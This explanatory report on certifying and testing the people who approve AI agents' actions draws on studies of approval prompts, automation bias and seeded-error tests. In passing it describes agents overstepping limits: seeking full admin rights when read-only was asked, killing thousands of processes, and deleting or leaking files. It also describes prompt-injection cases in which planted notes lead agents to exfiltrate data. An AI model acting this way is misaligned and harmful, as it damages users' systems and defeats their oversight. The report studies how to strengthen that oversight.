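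Holders of AI certificates can also renew them without having overseen an AI system, whereas a surgeon who renews at Deaconess has performed 20 robotic operations in two years. The continuing-education credits used for renewal show that holders have kept studying, which is useful in a field that changes this quickly.

### Checklists and tests

Regulators and auditors will have to decide what evidence of good oversight to accept. In a position paper, Langer and colleagues describe two approaches, a checklist and an empirical test, but they do not try out either one.

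An auditor with a checklist would confirm statements such as "the overseer has received adequate training" or "there is a stop button". Such an audit is cheap, and a company knows in advance what it has to do. But the company could satisfy every item and still have an overseer who misses most errors. The list also has no obvious end, because an auditor could keep adding items such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

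In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions they should have. This would give direct evidence of whether oversight works, but it requires experts to design and interpret the study, and they are expensive. A result from one workplace may not apply to another, since overseeing a self-driving car takes sustained attention and overseeing a hiring system may take ethical judgement. It's also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

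Hospitals face a similar choice between counting a surgeon's operations and reviewing videos of them, and most choose to count. AI companies may well do the same, particularly because the Act usually lets providers assess their own compliance before they sell a system. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The uncertainty could also discourage small businesses from using AI.

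They suggest combining the methods, for example by testing overseers when a checklist does not give a clear enough answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. A company with a stop button, a training record and a signed statement about automation bias would pass without its overseers being tested. It would probably be better to decide who is tested by the possible harm, so that overseers of irreversible or dangerous actions take a test whatever the checklist shows.

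Testing also needs cases in which the right answer is known. Langer and colleagues point out that right answers are hard to establish for fairness, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. Two experts might disagree about whether an overseer should have overruled a hiring decision, but they would be much less likely to disagree about a command that deletes a live customer database when the task was to remove old test records. For now, the people who approve coding agents' actions are therefore among the easier overseers to test, although Article 26(2) probably doesn't apply to most of them.

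## How well people catch harmful agent actions, and what practice and training change

Anthropic has tested more than a thousand people on whether to allow a coding agent's command, a decision that users of these agents make all day. It published the results in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in its automated reviewer outperforming people. The reviewer did better by a large enough margin that any bias from this interest probably doesn't change which performed better.

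### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about.

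Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
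| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated reviewer therefore raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point, and required someone to answer every prompt.

A second reviewer is most useful when the two reviewers make different mistakes, but the testers and the automated reviewer tended to make the same ones. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. If they had refused those 116 at their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 instead of 6. Perhaps some of the commands were harder for any reviewer to recognise as dangerous.

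Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two figures therefore come from different people. Some of those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the dangerous command's timing was random.

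It's hard to know how far the 13.6% applies to real work. The testers were not in their own codebases and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully, though perhaps not under a deadline. The testers also weren't certified overseers, and nobody had told them that looking for dangerous commands was their job. The study is good evidence that showing a prompt to a technically experienced person provides little protection, but much weaker evidence about someone a company has selected, trained and assigned to the task.

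#### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused prompts for harmless commands, so their ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts of all kinds, their d′, which measures this ability, would be about 0.8. That is well below the 2.1 of the careful reader in the earlier invented example. If they refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, the same rate as for harmful ones, their d′ would be zero.

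The article gives no false-alarm rate for the automated reviewer in this experiment either. It says that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. This suggests that the reviewer isn't constantly stopping work, but we can't tell from it how many of those blocks were mistakes.

A separate analysis covers real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work than the experiment, but users choose their own mode. People doing riskier work may prefer to approve commands themselves, which could account for some of the gap.

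### Why refusal rates don't measure competence

Users refuse 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. It may be right, since a plan arrives at a natural pause, in language the developer can follow. But a developer might also reject a safe plan because she prefers a different database, and that would not show whether she can spot a harmful one.

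The 3% refusal rate is just as hard to interpret. Two developers could each see 1,000 prompts, 5 of them harmful, and each refuse 30. If the first refuses all 5 harmful commands and 25 harmless ones, while the second refuses only harmless ones, both have a refusal rate of 3%, but the first has a detection rate of 100% and the second 0%. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the 5 harmful commands, a rate of 0.5%, so anyone judging by refusal rate would rank her as the least careful of the three.

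Refusal rates also leave out the prompts that users have turned off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Someone who has turned off the routine prompts sees fewer prompts, and probably more unusual ones, so their refusal rate isn't comparable with that of someone who sees them all.

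Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, such as by deleting them or leaking passwords. They judged that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (a few cases involved both). People tend to post about disasters, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails, but they suggest that it fails for reasons besides poor attention.

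### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt usually shows a command but not what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. An overseer who sees only that line has little to judge it by, even if they are expert and alert.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the display matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note in one of the documents leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

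Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment had been built from raw invoice rows. It didn't say whether this broke the user's rules.

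| Display | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ (calculated from these rates) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked events and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 seconds |

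Hossain and colleagues included legitimate requests, so their results can show whether people with fuller displays simply refused more of everything. From the first display to the last, the detection rate rose from 45% to 76%, and the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate requests refused, rose from about 8% to 14%. The rise in d′ suggests that people also got better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

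Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the fourth display reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It had no visible benefit when harm depended on a chain of steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display.

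Better information takes longer to read. At the median times, reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fourth display. The volunteers also rated the two fullest displays as considerably more demanding, so these displays probably suit high-stakes actions better than routine ones.

Even with the barest display, the volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two experiments used different people and tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to one cause. Still, the volunteers only had to review requests, and half the requests they saw were harmful. The testers were busy with another task and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to how most people oversee agents. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely encounter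 violations may behave differently from their volunteers.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in user studies of a computer-operating agent that people missed small but consequential errors when they checked a detailed list of the agent's steps. A new display from the same research helped people find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also increased users' false confidence.

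### More reviews, more approvals

Surgeons usually get faster over their first few dozen cases. If people who review agents' work improved with practice in a similar way, experienced reviewers should catch more harmful actions. The best long-term record of reviewers shows that they approve more of the work as they gain experience, which could have several explanations.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten equal groups. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest group to 42.4% in the latest, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per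 review.

The rise looks smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when each reviewer's first half is compared with the second half, mostly because the halves include the middle of the period. The change was statistically significant either way. Only about 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers gradually stopped looking hard after seeing many acceptable changes in a row. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that people who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

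More approvals and fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers are checking code less carefully. Better code would have the same effect, because reviewers would find fewer faults to comment on. Comments also don't measure how much a reviewer read, since someone can read every line of a good change and write nothing.

Reviewers may have good reason to trust the agents more. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and reviewers may have learned which kinds of change an agent handles well. Approving more of its work and spending less time reviewing it would then be sensible.

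Other results narrow the possible explanations but don't settle the question. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The typical size of agents' changes stayed about the same, so later ones weren't obviously simpler. Approval also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against the idea that the agents' updates explain everything. However, a team could also get better at giving its agent suitable tasks as it gained experience, so its reviewers would see better code.

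Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the quality of the code. The reviewers may have been right to approve more changes if the share of faulty ones fell, but if that share stayed the same, they were letting more faults through. This is a problem for certification because a reviewer with 200 approvals on record could be an expert or could have stopped reading the changes.

More experienced Claude Code users also give the agent more autonomy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports this from an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Again, the added autonomy could reflect complacency or sound judgement about when the agent needs watching.

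### Practice with the results shown

Reviewers often don't find out that they approved something bad. An experiment with programmers gives some indication of what happens when they do.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that the automatic checks caught in another two, and made an error that the checks missed in the last two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. After participants had done one task of each kind, the researchers showed them how their solutions had really performed.

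Participants fixed 10 of the 36 hidden errors (28%) before seeing these results and 18 of 35 (51%) afterwards. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so an easier second set doesn't explain the improvement. But there was no comparison group that continued without seeing the results, so it's impossible to separate the effect of feedback from that of another half-hour or so of practice. The participants had also just learned that the agent makes mistakes the checks don't catch, which would make most people more wary.

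That guardedness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and some errors were much harder than others (8% of participants fixed the hardest and 75% the easiest), although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, seeing an agent fail once wouldn't keep an overseer alert for long.

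The participants were poor judges of their own success. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the hidden error, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence barely fell after they saw their first results. An overseer's assurance that she checked everything is therefore weak evidence. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

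### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, skill in the underlying work was associated with catching errors, but experience with agents was not. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. People who often gave agents long tasks did no better than people who rarely did.

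This supports the hospital rule that a surgeon must be able to perform an operation conventionally before doing it with a robot. The equivalent rule for a coding agent would require the overseer to be able to program. There is much less evidence for requiring a certain number of hours with the agent.

An older experiment with radiologists showed that subject expertise has limits too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

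| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than the others, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. When the advice was right, the three groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at cases in which the AI was right could not have told its best readers from its worst. Overseers of a reliable agent will mostly see cases in which the agent is right.

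The effect is probably a different size in ordinary screening. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

Doctors can also be misled when an AI system fails to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. An overseer who relies on an automated reviewer to flag dangerous commands could likewise miss more of the ones it doesn't flag.

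Results outside medicine are similar. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%, so expertise reduced errors by only about ten percentage points.

Technical expertise doesn't seem to help in some situations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Few participants noticed anything wrong, though an alert that interrupted their work helped more than a notice at the start. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Li and colleagues think the professionals used their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output but didn't question how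 the agent had produced it.

If that is right, expertise helps an overseer catch faults in her own subject, such as a bug in a program, but not faults in what the agent has read or been told to do. A programmer who oversees a coding agent would need to know about both kinds of fault.

### Training

A randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan shows that even fairly thorough training leaves people vulnerable to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* enrolled 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

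Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

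Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have scored with the same flawed advice. The trial therefore shows how vulnerable physicians were after training, but not whether the training had made them less vulnerable, or by how much.

Measuring the effect of training requires a comparison with people who haven't had it. A limited search found no trial that randomly assigned overseers of AI agents to training or no training and compared how many harmful actions they stopped. The closest randomised trial it found involved school students and mathematics puzzles.

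In Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solved eight puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four. Beforehand, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

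The students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, which was a significant difference. Treating each rejection as a refusal gives a d′ of about 0.4 for these students and 0.7 for the others. With so few students these values are rough, but they suggest that the longer text made its readers more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A company that tested its overseers only on harmful actions could mistake a course with this effect for a successful one.

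The students spent about four minutes on the text on average, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a longer course. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce people's acceptance of wrong AI advice.

Training that includes practice may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils, most of them aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, all 116 solved science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each problem. Half of these prompts left out important information.

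Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for the others. The groups accepted the good prompts at similar rates (74% and 79%), so the workshop pupils, unlike the Estonian students, didn't reject many more of the good suggestions. After using a poor prompt, the workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time and the others 28%. They also seemed better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

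The comparison was not randomised, because which classes attended depended on the school's timetable. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. If they were less diligent than the others, their absence could have made the workshop look more effective than it was. The test also came only two days after the workshop. The result may not apply to engineers who have to stop a command while they are busy, since the pupils were children questioning a chatbot's answers about science.

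A proper trial with overseers would not be especially difficult. A company could train half of its overseers now and half later, and test both groups on harmful and harmless actions before the second group is trained. If each person saw one dangerous command and training doubled the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, about 135 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Anthropic's study had nearly four times as many people as both groups combined.

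## A performance test for overseers

A company can't tell from an overseer's ordinary work whether she would catch a harmful action, because she may hardly ever see one. Suppose, for illustration, that she answers 200 permission prompts a day and one in 10,000 of the actions she reviews is harmful. She would see a harmful action about once every 50 working days, or five times a year. Collecting 29 of them, enough for a fairly short test, would take almost six years. The company would also have to find out which of her approvals were mistakes.

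Seeded errors solve both problems. These are mistakes or harmful actions placed among ordinary items to see whether a reviewer catches them. An overseer can face dozens in a day, and the people who planted them know the right answers. The "forced error" mode that Spain's AI agency proposes works this way, but a certificate would also need a set number of errors and a pass mark.

### Choosing the errors

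In a test for people who oversee coding agents, the candidate would work in a copy of a real project, where nothing she approves can do damage. The agent does ordinary programming and occasionally asks permission for something harmful. Each harmful request needs a similar but legitimate counterpart, because otherwise a candidate could pass by refusing every request to delete something.

| Type of action | Seeded error | Legitimate look-alike | What the candidate has to check |
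|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Deletes live customer records during a clean-up of test records | Deletes the test records | Which database the command will reach |
| Publishing code | Sends private code to a public site | Sends the same code to the team's private store | Who can see the destination |
| Granting access | Gives a billing tool full administrative control | Gives it read-only access to billing | What the role allows, compared with the request |
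| Stopping programs | Stops every program on a shared system | Stops the agent's own stuck programs | Whose programs they are |
| Running a script | Runs a script that uploads passwords | Runs an ordinary script with the same name | What the script contains |

Anthropic describes real versions of three of these. Its automated reviewer stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs, and another that tried to get full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only billing access. Anthropic also notes that the same code upload can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code is sent.

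In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewer in Claude Code with 128 ambiguous requests about running and updating software systems. They varied the scope of the target, how far the damage could spread and the level of risk. A test for overseers could vary the same things. It would have to leave out any item on which experienced engineers disagree about the right answer, because the candidate's decision couldn't be marked right or wrong.

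The candidate must also be able to find the evidence. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the overseer can detect it, and she can interpret it. If the screen shows only a script's name and she can't open the file, a miss is due to the screen's design.

Severity matters too, because a candidate shouldn't be able to make up for missing a deleted customer database by catching several overwritten scratch files. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions from 0 to 10. An action that the user can fully reverse on their own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scores 10. A test for overseers could draw most of its errors from those scoring 7 or above, where organisations are most likely to want a person to decide, and report the detection rate for these errors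 separately.

The test could also fail anyone who approves a particularly serious error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) describes a test of how well people work with AI assistants, in which a critical failure ruins the result for a task, however good the rest of the work is. Only errors that a competent person working without AI would almost never make count as critical. A test for overseers would need a similar restriction. If it had ten critical errors and one miss meant failure, a person who catches 95% of such errors would fail about 40% of the time.

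### Time pressure and tools

The candidate should have other work to do during the test, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, where they caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Someone who spends 20 minutes only reviewing has an easier job. A more realistic test would give her a programming task with a deadline and place some of the seeded errors after an hour or more of harmless prompts.

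But her speed shouldn't count towards the score. Peh and colleagues record the time but leave it out of the marks, because a candidate who passes along the AI's work without reading it will always be the fastest.

The candidate should have the tools she would have at work, such as the ability to open files and question the agent. It's harder to decide whether she may ask another AI model for a verdict. Forbidding this would be unrealistic if her employer allows it, but allowing it could mean that the test measures the model's competence instead of hers.

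Peh and colleagues define the "AI floor" as the success rate of the best low-effort strategy, such as copying an AI's answer. They calculate that if an item's difficulty matches a person's ability, an item with a 50% floor gives only a third as much information about that person as it would with no floor. They recommend trying the low-effort strategies on every item before any candidate sees it.

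The obvious way for an overseer to save effort is to follow the automated reviewer's recommendations, which would have caught 89% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. The seeded errors that the automated reviewer lets through are therefore the most informative, and they are also the ones for which an organisation most needs a person.

### Ability and readiness to refuse

The test should score what the candidate does, because noticing a problem does not help if she approves the action anyway. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed much more with the planted errors than with correct ratings, but they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% without one.

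Measuring physical signs of attention is also no substitute for testing the overseer's decision. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' eye movements and heart activity while they reviewed an agent's code. Neither measure reliably distinguished people who fixed a hidden error from people who missed it.

In signal detection theory, a low detection rate can come from poor ability (a low d′) or from a high decision threshold, meaning that the person needs a lot of evidence before she refuses. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the threshold:

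c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the person leans towards approving, and a negative c means that she leans towards refusing.

The careful reader in the earlier example has a d′ of 2.1 and a c of 0.2. Suppose that after months of harmless prompts her threshold (c) rises to 1.2, while her ability (d′) stays the same. She would stop 44% of harmful actions instead of 80%, and about 1% of acceptable ones instead of 10%.

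The experts in *EduPanel* also caught 44% of planted errors, but they rejected 10% of correct ratings, so their d′ was only about 1.1. They need to get better at recognising errors, whereas the careful reader can already recognise them and needs to reject ratings more readily. The same training probably wouldn't suit both.

This example also shows why d′ alone would make a poor pass mark. The careful reader's d′ stays at 2.1 when her threshold rises, even though she now approves more than half of the harmful actions. A certificate should set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and assessors should use d′ and c to work out why someone failed.

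### How many errors the test needs

If a candidate's true detection rate is p, her chance of catching n independent seeded errors in a row is pⁿ. A candidate who catches 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore rules out a detection rate of 90% or less at the conventional 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 99% or less requires a perfect score on 299 errors.

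Requiring a perfect score would reject most of the people the test is meant to find. A person who truly catches 95% of errors would pass the 29-error test only about 23% of the time. Allowing a few misses would let more of these people pass, but the test must then be longer to stay as strict. Someone who catches 90% of errors is equally likely to pass any of the tests in this table.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if true detection rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 98% |
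|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 88% |
| 103 | 5 | 5% | 59% | 98% |
| 167 | 10 | 5% | 78% | Over 99% |

The longer tests take hours. If one prompt in ten contains a seeded error, the 29-error test has 290 prompts. Reviewing them would take 2.7 hours at about 33 seconds each, the median time for the most informative display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The 167-error test would take more than 15 hours, so an employer would have to spread it over several days or weeks. The 261 harmless prompts in the 29-error test also let the employer measure a false-alarm rate of around 10% to within about four percentage points.

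Retakes weaken the standard. A person who catches 90% of errors has a 5% chance of passing the 29-error test in one attempt, but a 13% chance of passing at least once in three.

These calculations also assume that the errors are independent and equally difficult. The hidden errors in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues differed so much in difficulty that a test's author could make almost anyone pass or fail by choosing among errors like them. Ten versions of the same deletion provide much less evidence than ten unrelated errors, because a candidate who knows how to spot that deletion will catch them all. A test result applies only to the mixture of errors in the test.

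### Stopping when the result is clear

A test doesn't need a fixed length. LC-CUSUM, the sequential test that researchers use to decide when a surgeon's results are good enough, can score an overseer after each seeded error. Suppose that an employer considers a miss rate of 5% acceptable and 20% unacceptable. The general formulas, as given in *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, then produce these scores:

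Catch: ln[(1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.20)] = +0.172

Miss: ln(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.386

A catch adds little to the candidate's running total because a poor reviewer also catches most errors. A miss subtracts much more because a poor reviewer is four times as likely as a good one to miss an error. One miss cancels about eight catches. As in the surgical version, the total never falls below zero, and the candidate passes when it reaches a set boundary.

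The employer has to find that boundary by simulation, because it depends on the two miss rates and on how long candidates can keep trying. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning* simulated 10,000 series of 120 procedures to set a boundary for trainees learning to choose the right implant size for hip replacements. It treated a 15% failure rate as acceptable and 30% as unacceptable, so its boundary of 1.63 wouldn't suit the overseers.

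Borrowing a pass mark from another test could be a serious mistake. If an overseers' test had 100 seeded errors and passed anyone who caught 13 in a row, as *HipSim* did for 13 successful procedures in a row, a reviewer who misses 20% of errors would pass about 70% of the time.

A rough calculation suggests a boundary of about 4.8 would reduce this reviewer's chance of passing within 100 seeded errors to around 4%. A candidate who caught every error would pass after 28, and one who missed 5% would need about 45 on average. An employer should check these figures by simulating its own test before using them.

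This version is easier for good reviewers than the 29-error test, partly because its standard is lower. It is designed to keep out people who miss 20% of errors, and someone who misses 10% could pass or fail. It also doesn't count false alarms, so a candidate who refused every prompt would pass as quickly as the test allows. The employer would need to score the harmless prompts separately and set a limit on wrong refusals.

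### From the test to the job

A candidate who sees a harmful action in one out of ten test prompts will expect to see more, but at work she might go weeks without seeing one. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a threat from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of threats that people missed. People also decide more quickly that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

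People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their decision threshold changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. There was no clear difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. Few of the studies made targets rarer than 1%.

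If the same is true of overseers, a test with many seeded errors could measure their ability fairly well and still overestimate how many harmful actions they would stop at work. The careful reader whose threshold rose is an example. But reading a command is quite different from searching an image. An overseer might also lose ability, for instance if she stopped opening the files that a command would run.

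#### Projected threats at airports

Because real threats are rare, airports test screeners with fake ones while they work. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out straight away that the threat was fake. Many countries require these tests. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who catches too few projected threats has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

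The projected threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

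Screeners at the airport caught 88% of projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how well they would detect real ones, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites other research in which baggage screeners had a miss rate as high as 95%. The two figures come from different screeners and methods, so they aren't directly comparable, but an airport shouldn't assume that screeners who catch 88% of projected threats would catch 88% of real ones.

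The scores may be better for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test. This is encouraging, but both tests use artificial threats, and neither measures how many real bombs a screener would find.

#### Seeded errors during ordinary work

An employer could do something similar with agents. Seeding one error a day among 200 prompts would give it 29 results in 29 working days, without taking the overseer away from her job. It could do this safely by changing only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did in its experiment. The employer would have to tell the overseer immediately afterwards, so that she didn't spend time investigating a fake attack.

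Seeding might also help overseers catch real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones and added trials that always contained a target. The students then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms. But when the students were looking for two different letters and all the added targets were the same letter, they improved only at finding that letter.

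An overseer who sees only seeded deletions might likewise look harder for deletions and no harder for data leaks. The effect may be less narrow in real work, because Becker and colleagues chose two letters with no features in common. Still, the risk is a good reason for employers to seed every type of harmful action they care about.

The type of feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more in studies that told people after every decision whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the added trials, all of which contained a target, and this improved accuracy. An employer should probably give feedback on the seeded errors and not on every harmless approval.

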